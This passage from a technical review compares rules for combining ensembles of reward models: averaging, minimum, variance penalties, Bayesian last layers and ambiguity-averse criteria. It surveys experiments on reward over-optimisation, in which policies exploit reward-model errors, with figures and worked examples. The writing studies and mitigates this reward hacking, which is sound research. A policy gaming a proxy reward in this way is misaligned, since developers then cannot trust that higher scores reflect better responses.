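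Suppose two members score response y₁ at 3 and 0, and response y₂ at 1 and 1. Maxmin picks y₂. If the second member adds 5 points to both responses on this prompt, the scores become 3 and 5 for y₁ and 1 and 6 for y₂, and maxmin picks y₁. The smooth rule with α = 1 also switches from y₂ to y₁. The average score is half a point higher for y₁ in both cases.

These constants can be large. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions and compared their scores on a scale from 1 to 20. For reasoning prompts, the median variance across models was 4.44 for the better response's score, but only 0.01 for the gap between the better and worse responses' scores. If the errors in the two scores had been independent, the gap would have varied more than either score, so nearly all of the apparent disagreement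 came from constants that each model added to both scores. For chat prompts the two figures were 3.81 and 1.38, so some of the disagreement was about the responses themselves.

Standardising each member's scores over the whole dataset does not solve this, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) note in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, because the constants vary from prompt to prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues instead add a term to the training loss:

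−log P(chosen preferred to rejected) + η · (r(chosen) + r(rejected))²

Here η is a small positive number. The extra term is zero when the two scores are equal and opposite, so a pair with a gap of 2 ends up near +1 and −1. Members trained on the same pairs then all place zero at the midpoint of each pair's scores. If they are trained on different pairs, their zeros may mark different levels of quality, because a pair of excellent answers and a pair of poor ones are both centred on zero.

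The other repair is to subtract the reward of a reference response to the same prompt, scoring each response by R_i(y) − R_i(y_ref), which removes the constant exactly. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) subtracts reference rewards in its training objective, mainly to stop the objective becoming too pessimistic. However, each member's error about the reference then affects every response to that prompt. If errors on different responses are independent and equally large, using one reference doubles the variance of the error, while averaging over four raises it by only a quarter.

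### Seeds, resamples and pretraining runs

The easiest way to get different reward models is to change the random seed in training. A prior with equal weights on five seeds describes a developer who picks one of five training runs at random, and the spread of scores across the runs shows how much a score depends on chance in training. Every run uses the same comparisons and the same pretrained network, so the spread leaves out errors that come from either.

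*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses an especially narrow version, with ten reward heads of 2,048 parameters each on one frozen language model. If such heads are linear and trained to completion, they agree on every feature the comparisons carry information about and differ only on the rest, where each head keeps its random starting values. Their disagreement can flag an unfamiliar response, but its size depends on the scale of the random initialisation, which was not chosen to represent a belief.

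*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) studies ensembles of simplified networks with fixed random features and more parameters than data points. It shows that the variance across ensemble members measures how much predictions would change if the model had more capacity. This variance matches a Bayesian posterior variance only under special assumptions, such as normally distributed features, and can otherwise differ from it considerably.

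Bootstrapping varies the training data between ensemble members. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, randomly gave each comparison a weight of either 2 or 0, separately for each member. The spread in their scores then also reflects sampling error, which is how much the scores would have differed with another batch of comparisons from the same annotators. It does not reflect a bias found throughout the dataset, such as a preference for confident prose, because every resample contains that bias.

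Separate pretraining runs produce different internal representations of text. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons from the two preference datasets, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points. But given the same 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked a different response highest more than half the time.

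This spread captures uncertainty that varying only the fine-tuning seed does not, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that it also made ensembles perform better. Obtaining it takes a lot of compute, and it still doesn't reflect errors from the training corpus and preference data that the models share.

### A Bayesian last layer

A developer can also obtain a continuous μ from one network. The network turns a response into an embedding z, a list of numbers, and a final linear layer with weights θ computes the reward θᵀz. A Bayesian last layer treats θ as uncertain. It starts from a normal prior with mean zero and precision τ (the inverse of the variance) and updates on the comparisons. The exact posterior has no simple form, so developers use the Laplace approximation, a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting weights. Its inverse covariance matrix is

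H = τI + Σ p(1 − p) · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

where the sum runs over the comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, and p is the predicted probability of the choice. The variance of a response's reward is then zᵀH⁻¹z.

With a single feature, H is a number. Suppose τ = 1 and the data contain 100 nearly even comparisons between responses that differ by one unit on that feature. Each comparison adds a quarter to H, so H = 26, and the reward of a response with five units of the feature has a variance of 25/26, or 0.96. If no comparison had varied the feature, H would be 1 and the variance 25. Because the posterior is normal, the smooth rule equals the mean minus α/2 times the variance. With α = 1, the penalty is 0.48 in the first case and 12.5 in the second.

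The normal posterior also gives the variance of a whole policy's expected reward. That expected reward is θᵀz̄, where z̄ is the average embedding of the policy's responses, so its variance is z̄ᵀH⁻¹z̄ and the policy-level rule doesn't require sampling reward models. This is an advantage over an ensemble of five, which gives only a very rough estimate of the variance.

A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic, is another form of the prompt constant. It is the same for both responses, so it contributes nothing to H, and its variance stays at the prior level however much data the developer collects. Using z − z_ref in place of z removes the feature.

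Zhang and colleagues build their matrix from the embeddings of individual responses, not from the differences between paired responses. This avoids inflated variances for topics that appear often, but it also produces low variances for features that both responses in every pair share equally. For example, a thousand comparisons between equally long answers provide no evidence about how people value length, yet this matrix would give length a low variance.

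The method takes little compute. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies it after training to a head of about 512 parameters and leaves the rest of the pipeline unchanged. Its weakness is that it takes the embedding as given. If the embedding barely distinguishes a real citation from an invented one, the posterior on θ can be narrow even though the reward is badly wrong. Zhang and colleagues defend the approach by arguing that pretraining on huge amounts of text produces embeddings that generalise well, so most of the unreliability lies in the final weights. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) relies less on this assumption because it applies the Laplace approximation to low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices that fine-tuning adds inside the network.

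### Weights from held-out data and from judgement

Equal weights ignore the possibility that some members are better than others. The Bayesian correction is to multiply each member's prior weight by the probability it gave to a set of held-out human choices. If L_i is member i's average loss on N held-out comparisons and the members start equal, then

μ_i is proportional to exp(−N · L_i)

With 1,000 comparisons, a member with a loss of 0.60 gets exp(10), or about 22,000, times the weight of a member with a loss of 0.61. The ensemble is then effectively one model, so the smooth rule no longer provides a hedge. This weighting would be right if one member were exactly correct, but when all of them are approximations, it puts nearly complete confidence in the one that happens to fit best.

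A developer can weaken the update by multiplying the exponent by a factor below 1. A factor of 0.1 reduces the ratio to 2.7, but the developer then has another setting to choose. Held-out likelihood also measures accuracy only on responses like those in the dataset. The 25 models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained scored nearly the same on this measure but differed when used to pick the best of many responses.

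None of these weights accounts for uncertainty about what the developer should measure. One reward model might predict which medical answer people like on first reading, and another which answer they prefer after a doctor has checked it. More comparisons of either kind would make the corresponding model more accurate, but wouldn't settle which model to follow. The developer can assign credences, say 30 per cent to the first and 70 per cent to the second. These express a judgement about the goal and don't include the statistical error within each model, which needs its own distribution.

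Weighting reward models by credence also requires their scores to share a common unit, which Bradley-Terry scores lack. Suppose first-time readers prefer y₁ to y₂ 90 per cent of the time, a score gap of 2.20, while checked judgements favour y₂ 60 per cent of the time, a gap of 0.41. The credence-weighted average ranks y₁ higher until the credence in the checked judgements passes 84 per cent. The first-time readers have more influence only because they agree with one another more, which does not show that their preference matters more.

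### How near-copies distort the weights

Equal weights also give near-copies too much influence, which can reverse the smooth rule's choice. Suppose three distinct members score a response 3, 1 and −1, and the developer then adds two copies of one of them, still with equal weights:

| Ensemble | Averaging | Smooth, α = 1 | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, −1 | 1.0 | −0.04 | −1 |
| 3, 3, 3, 1, −1 | 1.8 | 0.44 | −1 |
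| 3, 1, −1, −1, −1 | 0.2 | −0.54 | −1 |

The smooth rule at first prefers a safe response that every member scores at 0.2 to the disputed response. Adding two more copies of the member that scores the disputed response highest reverses this preference, even though the copies add no new evidence. If the copies differ slightly, the minimum can change too, but only by about the size of the differences.

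Correcting the weights requires knowing how far the members' errors overlap. Afrin and Shihab use an effective number of judges,

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

where J is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. In their audit of real reward models, panels of four had an effective size of about 1.5.

One way to do this is to choose the weights that minimise the variance of the average error. If three members have equally large errors, the first two correlate at 0.9 and the third is independent, those weights are about 26, 26 and 49 per cent. But estimating the correlations requires an outside measure of quality. Two members may agree because one is nearly a copy of the other or because both are right, and we cannot tell which from their scores alone.

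### Whether disagreement predicts error

Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement among an ensemble's members shows where the ensemble is wrong. They trained an "oracle" reward model on a large set of human comparisons of summaries and sampled new labels from its predictions, so they knew the true preference probability for every pair. They then trained ensembles on part of the data and measured each ensemble's error and the variance of its members' predicted probabilities for each pair.

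The rank correlation between variance and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and at most 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 0.36 explains about 13 per cent of the variation. Bootstrapping made no significant difference. Offsets between the members' scores cannot explain the weak correlation, because a predicted preference depends only on the gap between two scores. Gleave and Irving suspect that the correlation is weak because the members share a pretrained model, which fits the later findings of Eisenstein and colleagues.

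The ensembles' average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated. When they gave a 70 per cent chance that people would prefer a summary, people preferred it about that often. But the smooth rule needs the spread around the average, which can be uninformative even when the average is well calibrated. The experiment covered only summarisation, with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

In *RewardUQ*, the broadest recent test, Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026) compared ensembles of small heads, ensembles of low-rank adapters, random dropout (switching off parts of the network at random) and a Bayesian last layer. They trained these on three preference datasets, using networks of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on RewardBench. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but did worse than the head ensembles after training on one of the datasets.

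The starting network mattered more than the method. Head ensembles and Bayesian last layers improved markedly when the frozen network was already a good reward model, as expected, since both use a fixed embedding. Yang and colleagues also call centring the rewards "a crucial practical step", because offsets otherwise inflate the standard deviations.

All four methods had low calibration errors, including for the upper and lower bounds on predicted preferences. Low error on the bounds is easy to achieve, because a bound is penalised only when the observed frequency falls outside it, so an interval from 0 to 100 per cent would score perfectly. Yang and colleagues therefore also ranked the methods by how often they were confidently right and how rarely they were confidently wrong. They did not train policies against the reward models, so the results cover ordinary test pairs, not responses that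 optimisation has selected because of errors in those models.

Zhang and colleagues sampled responses from a policy every ten steps of PPO training, using a 13-billion-parameter gold model and 7-billion-parameter proxies. Their last-layer uncertainty rose as the gap between proxy and gold scores widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models did not rise steadily on the summarisation task, even when the number of models was increased to five. This is encouraging for the last-layer method, but uncertainty and the score gap will correlate if both grow during training, even if the uncertainty cannot identify the bad responses to a given prompt.

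Process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer, fail in a different way. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) compares these estimates with measured success rates and finds that uncalibrated models consistently overestimate success. The bias is larger for harder problems and weaker solvers, and a spread around the biased estimate does not reveal it. Calibration largely removes the bias, but requires answers that can be checked.

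### When to trust the weights, and what to do without them

A developer can test μ on the responses that matter by sampling from a partly trained policy, pairing each response with a reference response, and selecting the pairs for which the weighted average of the members' predictions gives the policy's response about a 90 per cent chance of winning. Fresh annotators then judge two groups of these pairs, those on which the members agree and those on which they disagree. If μ is sound, the policy's response wins about 90 per cent of the time in both groups. If it wins 90 per cent of the agreed pairs but only 70 per cent of the disputed ones, the average overrates disputed responses and a penalty is justified. A hundred judgements per group are enough to detect a difference that large.

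A test of this kind supports μ only for policies close to the one that produced the responses, so the developer has to repeat it as training changes the policy. It also depends on the annotators judging what the developer cares about. The weights are therefore most reliable when the goal is settled, the developer can keep collecting new judgements, near-identical reward models split one weight between them, and training stays close to responses that people have checked.

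Where only a range of weights is defensible, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule can take the minimum over a set M of priors:

V(y) = min over μ in M of Σ μ_i R_i(y)

In the earlier example, the safe response A scores 1 from all five members, the bad response B scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and −1, and the good response D scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0. If M allows any weights up to 40 per cent per member, the worst-case value is 1.4 for B and 1.2 for D, so both still beat A. The rule protects only against weights inside M, not against the possibility that M itself is wrong.

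Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, address that possibility. They distinguish "structured" models, which have a scientific or other substantive rationale, from "unstructured" ones, which have none and serve only to represent ways the structured models might be wrong. An adversary can choose freely among the structured models and pays a price, proportional to KL divergence, for moving outside them. One reading they offer treats the structured set as the predictions that follow from alternative priors. Applied to an ensemble, with 1/α as the price, the rule becomes

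V(y) = min over μ in M of −(1/α) log Σ μ_i exp(−αR_i(y))

This is the smooth rule's certainty equivalent under the least favourable prior in M. If M contains a single prior, it is the smooth rule. As α falls to zero, it becomes the previous formula, which Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues describe as neutral towards misspecification. In this sense, maxmin over a set of priors assumes that the set is good enough.

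With the same 40 per cent cap, the new rule rejects B when α exceeds 0.20 and also rejects D when α exceeds 0.41. With equal weights, these thresholds were 0.69 and 1.39. At α = 0.3, D is worth 1.05, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.81, which is the correct order. Allowing for doubt about the weights already makes the rule more cautious, so a developer who does this should choose a smaller α.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive their general criterion from two rankings. The first places one option above another if it does better under every structured model, after allowing for misspecification of each. This ranking is easy to defend to others but leaves many pairs unranked. The second ranks every pair. It agrees with the first wherever the first applies and otherwise cautiously prefers a sure outcome to an uncertain one, which is why the criterion takes a minimum.

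The adversary cannot give weight to an outcome that every structured model rules out. With a finite list of members, the value therefore never drops below the lowest score, and an error common to all of them goes unpenalised. Combining the criterion with Bayesian last layers loosens this limit, since a normal distribution has no lowest value. If account k of what people want gives a response a mean lead of m_k over the reference and a variance of s_k², the rule values it at

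V(y) = min over k of (m_k − (α/2) · s_k²)

This suits a developer who has a usable posterior within each account but no credences across accounts. Suppose α = 1, first-reading preferences give a medical answer a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.5, and doctor-checked preferences give it a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 2. The two values are 2.75 and 0.5, and the answer is worth the lower one, 0.5. If further checked comparisons cut the second variance to 0.5 without changing the mean, the answer would be worth 1.25. The leads must still be in comparable units, because otherwise the account with the smaller numbers tends to set the minimum.

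## What experiments show when the rules are compared

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether caution about disagreement among reward models leads to better responses. They use each rule to select responses or train a model, then score the results with a quality measure not used in the optimisation. Cautious rules did clearly better in the earliest comparison, where the reward models were tiny and a quarter of their training labels were wrong. In later comparisons, plain averaging usually did about as well or slightly better.

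### Tiny reward models and wrong labels

The results that most favour caution come from Coste and colleagues, who adapted the gold-model experiment to ensembles. Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open language model. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward and labelled pairs of responses to about 46,000 prompts. Human annotators often disagree, so in one version of the experiment the researchers flipped a random 25 per cent of the labels. They then trained five reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each, and compared averaging their scores, taking the minimum and applying a variance penalty with λ = 0.5.

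The experiments used best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500. At the largest n, the ensembles' gold scores were up to about 30 per cent higher than the average single reward model's with clean labels, and up to about 75 per cent higher with noisy labels. Taking the ensemble's minimum or penalising its variance never led to over-optimisation. Averaging also avoided it with clean labels, but with noisy labels the gold score peaked and then fell.

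Coste and colleagues also measured each rule's win rate, which is how often its choice had a higher gold score than a single reward model's choice for the same prompt. The rules were much closer on this measure. With noisy labels, the win rate was 57.8 per cent for averaging, 58.2 per cent for the variance penalty and 58.3 per cent for the minimum. One possible explanation is that averaging chose very bad responses on a few prompts and did as well as the other rules on the rest, which would lower its average score but hardly change its win rate.

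The rules differed more under reinforcement learning. After PPO training on noisy reward models of 7 million parameters, the averaging policy won 50.8 per cent of contests against policies trained on a single model, compared with 57.9 per cent for the minimum and 59.0 per cent for the variance penalty. With reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, averaging won 56.2 per cent and the variance penalty 63.1 per cent. The standard deviations are about 3.5 points, so the gap of about seven points is suggestive at each size and more convincing because it appears at both.

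Without a KL penalty (β = 0), both cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. With β = 0.01, they stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score, and this held when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger (β = 0.2), which lowered the final gold score considerably. For averaging with noisy labels, the best coefficient they tried was 0.1.

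With noisy labels, the variance across ensemble members grew about 2.5 times during training on their average reward, but only by about 20 per cent with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. Training on the average evidently led the policy towards responses on which the members disagreed. The small increase under the penalty is weaker evidence that the penalty works, because training against variance will lower it whether or not the responses improve.

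Some of the ensembles' advantage comes from not having to pick a single reward model, and any rule that uses all five has this advantage, whether or not it is cautious. When Coste and colleagues optimised against each of the five models separately, some led to over-optimisation and others did not. The model with the highest validation loss was one of those that did not, so a developer could not have used validation loss to find the safe ones.

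The sample answers show how weak these policies were. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model named the right one, then wrote sentence after sentence about how it is a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty gave a shorter answer, but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is a short drive to the south.

### Human preferences and larger reward models

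Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on human preferences instead of a gold model's labels. Two of their tasks, summarising Reddit posts and writing an assistant's next reply in a dialogue, allow a full comparison of rules. For each prompt, they drew 64 summaries or 32 replies and scored them with an ensemble of five reward models. They picked the response with the highest mean, median, minimum, or mean minus one standard deviation of the five scores. They then used a larger reward model to judge whether the pick was better than an ordinary response from the same policy.

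The next table gives the win rates for their largest reward models, which had 3 billion parameters. In the "fine-tuning" columns, the five members share one pretrained network and differ only in their fine-tuning seed. In the "pretraining" columns, each member comes from its own pretraining run.

| Rule | Summaries, fine-tuning | Summaries, pretraining | Dialogue, fine-tuning | Dialogue, pretraining |
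|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

Every rule improved on a single reward model, which won 85.3 per cent on summaries and 77.9 per cent on dialogue. The mean came first in all four columns. Eisenstein and colleagues judged the minimum inferior overall but stressed that the differences between rules were small.

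Eisenstein and colleagues ran the same comparison with reward models of 220 million and 770 million parameters, which makes 12 ensembles across the two tasks. The mean beat the minimum on the judge's average score in nine of them. The minimum came last in all six dialogue ensembles. The three ensembles where it beat the mean were all for summarisation and used these smaller reward models. With the smallest models and separate pretraining, for example, the minimum averaged −0.09 and the mean −0.13. They suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem for small reward models on summarisation.

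With five members, the mean minus one standard deviation is about as cautious as the minimum, which makes the two useful to compare. The penalised mean scored higher in nine of the 12 ensembles, the minimum scored higher in two, and they tied in one. Using all five scores therefore usually worked slightly better than using only the lowest, as one would expect if a single mistaken score sometimes causes the minimum rule to reject a good response.

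For reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues give results for every rule except the minimum. They trained a separate policy for each KL coefficient, for a fixed number of steps that brought it roughly to convergence. The dialogue task with the smallest reward models shows over-optimisation most clearly. The table gives the larger judge's average score at two values of β:

| Reward used in training | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 |
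|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean minus one standard deviation | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean minus one standard deviation | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Halving β made every policy worse. The deviation penalty helped a little when the ensemble members shared a pretrained network, but hurt when they did not. With the largest reward models, the ensembles kept improving as β fell to 0.01, and the mean and the penalised mean finished within 0.1 of each other.

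The judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model, as the judge. Ensembles still beat single reward models, but PaLM 2's ratings showed more over-optimisation in the policies trained with reinforcement learning. Some of it came from habits that every reward model in the ensemble scored highly, so no rule for combining the scores could have corrected it.

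### Better members or a better rule

A developer could spend a fixed budget on more varied reward models, while changing the rule costs almost nothing. Variety mattered more than the rule in the summarisation experiments. Using separately pretrained models instead of models with shared pretraining raised the mean's win rate by 2.7 points. Switching from the minimum to the mean raised the win rate by 1.7 points when the models were pretrained separately. Even the minimum over separately pretrained models beat the mean over models with shared pretraining.

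On dialogue, by contrast, the choice between the mean and the minimum mattered more than separate pretraining. Replacing the minimum with the mean added 2.4 points to the win rate, while separate pretraining added 1.1 points to the mean's win rate. By average score, the choice of rule mattered slightly more than pretraining at all three model sizes. When PaLM 2 was the judge, separate pretraining gave a statistically significant improvement on summaries but not on dialogue. It is therefore too strong to say that the members always matter more than the rule, though separate pretraining raised the mean's score in all six comparisons.

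Adding members to the ensemble seems to bring diminishing returns. Coste and colleagues found a noticeable improvement between three members and four, but usually little between four and five. They tried no more than five, so their experiments do not test the concern that taking the minimum becomes too cautious in a large ensemble.

### Correct answers as the measure of quality

Both of these comparisons used another model to judge the final responses. Afrin and Shihab avoided this in August 2026 by using school mathematics problems, where they could judge a response by whether its answer was correct. A language model with 360 million parameters generated 32 answers to each of 320 problems. Five publicly available reward models, three from one model family and two from others, scored the answers. Afrin and Shihab kept 120 problems for the final test and used the other 200 to fit the rules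 and estimate errors.

They compared six ways of choosing an answer. Besides the mean and the minimum, these were the reward model that looked best beforehand, the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, a weighted mean designed to cancel the members' errors, and CARE, a published method that tries to correct for influences the judges share. Converted from proportions to whole problems, the results on the test set were:

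| Rule | Correct answers chosen, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation | 13 |
| Error-cancelling weights | 13 |
| Mean | 12 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Best single reward model | 9 |

The cautious rules answered one more problem correctly than the mean did. The 95 per cent interval for that difference runs from two fewer correct answers to five more, so the experiment does not show which rule is better.

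The language model that wrote the answers was also too weak to give the rules many correct answers to choose from. About 3 per cent of its answers were right, and only 44 of the 120 test problems had a correct answer among the 32 candidates, so every rule was bound to fail on the other 76. There is firmer evidence that using an ensemble helps. Five reward models together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did on average, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

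Afrin and Shihab also measured how far the winning answer's score overstated its quality, after removing offsets that affect every answer to a problem equally. The rules differed more clearly on this measure, and every rule except the error-cancelling weights did worse than the mean. This fits the earlier calculation for independent errors, in which the minimum of five errors varied more than their mean, so choosing the answer with the highest score picked up more error.

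### Dividing by the variance instead of subtracting it

Some later studies use disagreement in a different way. Banerjee and colleagues attached 20 small reward heads to one network with a billion parameters. They trained each policy against a single head and estimated the variance σ² from the other 19. They compared three training signals:

- the raw score, R
- a variance penalty, R − 0.1σ²
- an inverse-variance score, (R − c)/σ², where c is an average score that gives more weight to responses with low variance.

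Suppose c = 2, one response has a score of 5 and a variance of 4, and another has a score of 3 and a variance of 1. The penalty changes their scores to 4.6 and 2.9, so the first response, which is more disputed, stays well ahead. Division changes them to 0.75 and 1, so the first response falls behind. A response with a score of −1 and the same variance of 4 would get −0.75. Division therefore moves unreliable scores towards the average from both sides, which resembles Bayesian shrinkage more than pessimism.

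Banerjee and colleagues counted a training run as a failure if the policy's gold score ended no higher than it started. They evaluated each run at its last checkpoint within a given KL distance of the starting policy. The table gives the failure rates for a 7-billion-parameter policy.

| Training signal | KL up to 0.5, 20 heads | KL up to 8, 20 heads | KL up to 8, 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 27.7% | 64.3% | 74.0% |
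| Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | 26.7% | 62.3% | 74.0% |
| Inverse-variance score | 7.0% | 4.7% | 14.5% |

The penalty made almost no difference, while division prevented most failures. Division helped less for a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, where the failure rates at the larger distance were 37.8, 37.2 and 24.7 per cent.

The test was unfavourable to the variance penalty, so the result is weaker evidence against it than it looks. Banerjee and colleagues did not tune λ for their own reward heads. They used 0.1, which they describe as the best setting found by Coste and colleagues, but Coste and colleagues named 0.5 for best-of-n. Banerjee and colleagues also subtracted the penalty from one head's score, whereas the original method subtracts it from the ensemble mean. The heads were inaccurate too, averaging 58.6 per cent accuracy on held-out human preferences. The experiment did not test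 averaging or the minimum, so it cannot rank the rules for combining an ensemble.

Their simulations explain better why a penalty can fail. They gave 50 options fixed true rewards, added unbiased noise whose variance differed between options, and solved for the best small change to a uniform policy. The change made the policy worse 16 per cent of the time with the raw scores and 29 per cent of the time with a variance penalty of λ = 1. The figure was about 6 per cent with the variance-aware method that inverse-variance scoring is meant to imitate. The noise was unrelated to an option's quality, so subtracting the variance only distorted the ranking. A penalty can help only if high variance is a sign of overrating, as it may be after heavy optimisation.

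Dividing by the variance can be unreliable when there are only a few members, because the estimated variance can be close to zero by chance. In another simulation, using variances estimated from three members gave a failure rate of 5.2 per cent, compared with 3.4 per cent for ignoring variance. With five members the rate was 2.3 per cent. For the language-model experiments, Banerjee and colleagues set a floor under the variance so that no tiny estimate could dominate.

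*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* multiplies the KL penalty by the variance of the reward estimates, σ², so a policy is penalised more for moving towards responses whose estimates vary more. It compares 80 policies trained with this penalty with 80 trained by ordinary PPO, for each of several combinations of policy and reward model. The true rewards of the variance-aware policies varied less. However, a typical variance of 4, similar to what Banerjee and colleagues measured in a ten-member ensemble, would make the penalty about four times as strong. That alone would make the policies more alike, because it would keep them closer to their common starting point. A comparison with ordinary PPO at a higher β would show whether the variance itself contributed anything.

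### A different meaning of pessimism

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) concludes that more conservative training leads to more reward hacking later, but its experiment does not test taking the minimum over reward models or penalising their disagreement. The paper uses "pessimism" to mean a larger β in DPO, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point during a first stage of training on fixed data. The second stage trained every policy against the plain mean of three reward models.

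The evidence for the paradox is also thin. Sahoo and colleagues tested three values of β, about 0.3, 1 and 2.4, on a 14-billion-parameter policy that answered mathematics problems. Their measure of damage rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as β increased. If β had no effect, three results would still appear in increasing order by chance one time in six. The larger values of β also strengthened the KL penalty in the second stage, so the runs differed in more than their first-stage training.

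The measure is unstable. It takes the growth of the learned reward minus the growth of the true accuracy, each divided by its starting value, and counts only the moments when this gap is positive. For most of training the gap was negative, meaning that accuracy had grown more than the learned reward on this scale, and at one point it reached about −3 million. The formula would produce a number like that if a policy got no problems right in the first evaluation and about a third of them right later, because the starting accuracy in the denominator would be close to zero.

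### How close the tests come to the smooth rule

None of these experiments tests the exponential form of the smooth rule on an ensemble. Montero and colleagues trained policies with the same formula, but applied it to scores for separate criteria. The most similar rules that researchers have tested on ensembles are the variance penalty and the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

The variance penalty is the closer of the two to the smooth rule. With λ = 0.5, it gives similar values to the exponential form of the smooth rule with α = 1 as long as disagreement is mild. For the scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, the penalty gives 0.72 and the smooth rule 0.70. If the last score is −3, they give −1.08 and −1.46. The success of the variance penalty in the experiments of Coste and colleagues is therefore good evidence for the smooth rule if most disagreements in their ensembles were about a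 point or less, but weaker evidence if large, one-sided disagreements determined which responses scored highest.

Scoring responses by the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation lacks the feature that distinguishes the smooth rule from maxmin. In the earlier example with three responses, the bad response B has a mean 1.2 above that of the safe response A and a standard deviation of 1.6. The good response D has a mean 0.6 above A's and a standard deviation of 0.8. Both score below A once the multiple exceeds 0.75. B has twice the stakes of D, which doubles both the gain and the penalty, so this rule can never accept D while rejecting B.

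For this reason, the results of Eisenstein and colleagues and of Afrin and Shihab are evidence about caution in general, but not about whether a penalty should grow faster than the stakes. Of the rules in these experiments, only the variance penalty grows faster than the stakes. Only Coste and colleagues tested it against both averaging and the minimum, and it performed about as well as the minimum. All the ensemble experiments scored each response separately, so they provide no evidence about applying the smooth rule to a whole policy.

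### Why the results conflict

The experiments differed greatly in how much they optimised. By the usual formula, choosing the best of 12,500 responses moves the policy 8.4 nats from its starting point. The best of 64 moves it 3.2 nats, and the best of 32, which Afrin and Shihab also used, moves it 2.5. Reward models usually make larger errors on unusual responses, and a larger search finds more of them. As this would suggest, cautious rules helped most in the experiment with the largest search.

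The reward models differed too. A network with 44 million parameters, trained on labels of which 25 per cent were wrong, gives more erratic scores than one with 3 billion parameters trained on human choices. Each study also provides a check on this explanation. Coste and colleagues found that averaging was safe in best-of-n when the labels were clean. Eisenstein and colleagues found that cautious rules did slightly better on summaries when the reward models were small.

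This pattern agrees with the earlier analysis of averaging, in which penalising disagreement helps when errors are much larger for some responses than for others. Weak reward models and heavy optimisation both make such uneven errors more likely.

In dialogue, however, the mean beat the minimum even with the smallest reward models, scoring an average of 0.69 against 0.62 under separate pretraining. Perhaps 32 replies were too few for the worst errors to appear, or the ensemble members disagreed for reasons unrelated to overrating, such as differences in taste among the annotators. The experiments do not distinguish these explanations.

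The experiments also suggest that a developer who does not know whether caution will help loses less by being somewhat cautious, at least when using reinforcement learning with unreliable reward models. In the best-of-n experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues with their largest reward models, choosing the minimum instead of the mean lowered the win rate by 0.5 to 2.4 points. In the PPO experiments of Coste and colleagues with noisy labels, choosing the mean instead of a cautious rule lowered the win rate by about seven points. The two sets of win rates have different baselines, so they are only roughly comparable.

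All of these policies are far smaller than the models companies deploy in 2026. Larger reward models should have smaller errors, which favours averaging, but companies also optimise harder, which favours caution. These experiments cannot show which effect is stronger at that scale.

### What a fair comparison requires

A tuned penalty has an advantage over an untuned minimum. Coste and colleagues tried several values of λ and used the best-performing one for their main best-of-n results. Suppose five values are equally good, and each measured result has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the five will look 1.16 points better than it is, on average, while the minimum is tested only once. The penalty also reduces to averaging when λ = 0, so after enough tuning it should seldom do much worse than averaging. By contrast, Eisenstein and colleagues fixed their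 penalty at one standard deviation, and Banerjee and colleagues took theirs from another experiment.

The minimum can also have settings, such as the number of members or whether to use the second-lowest score instead. A fair test would try the same number of settings for each rule, choose among them on one set of prompts, and score each rule's best setting once on another set. Afrin and Shihab chose their penalty without looking at the test problems, but they tried no alternative settings for the minimum.

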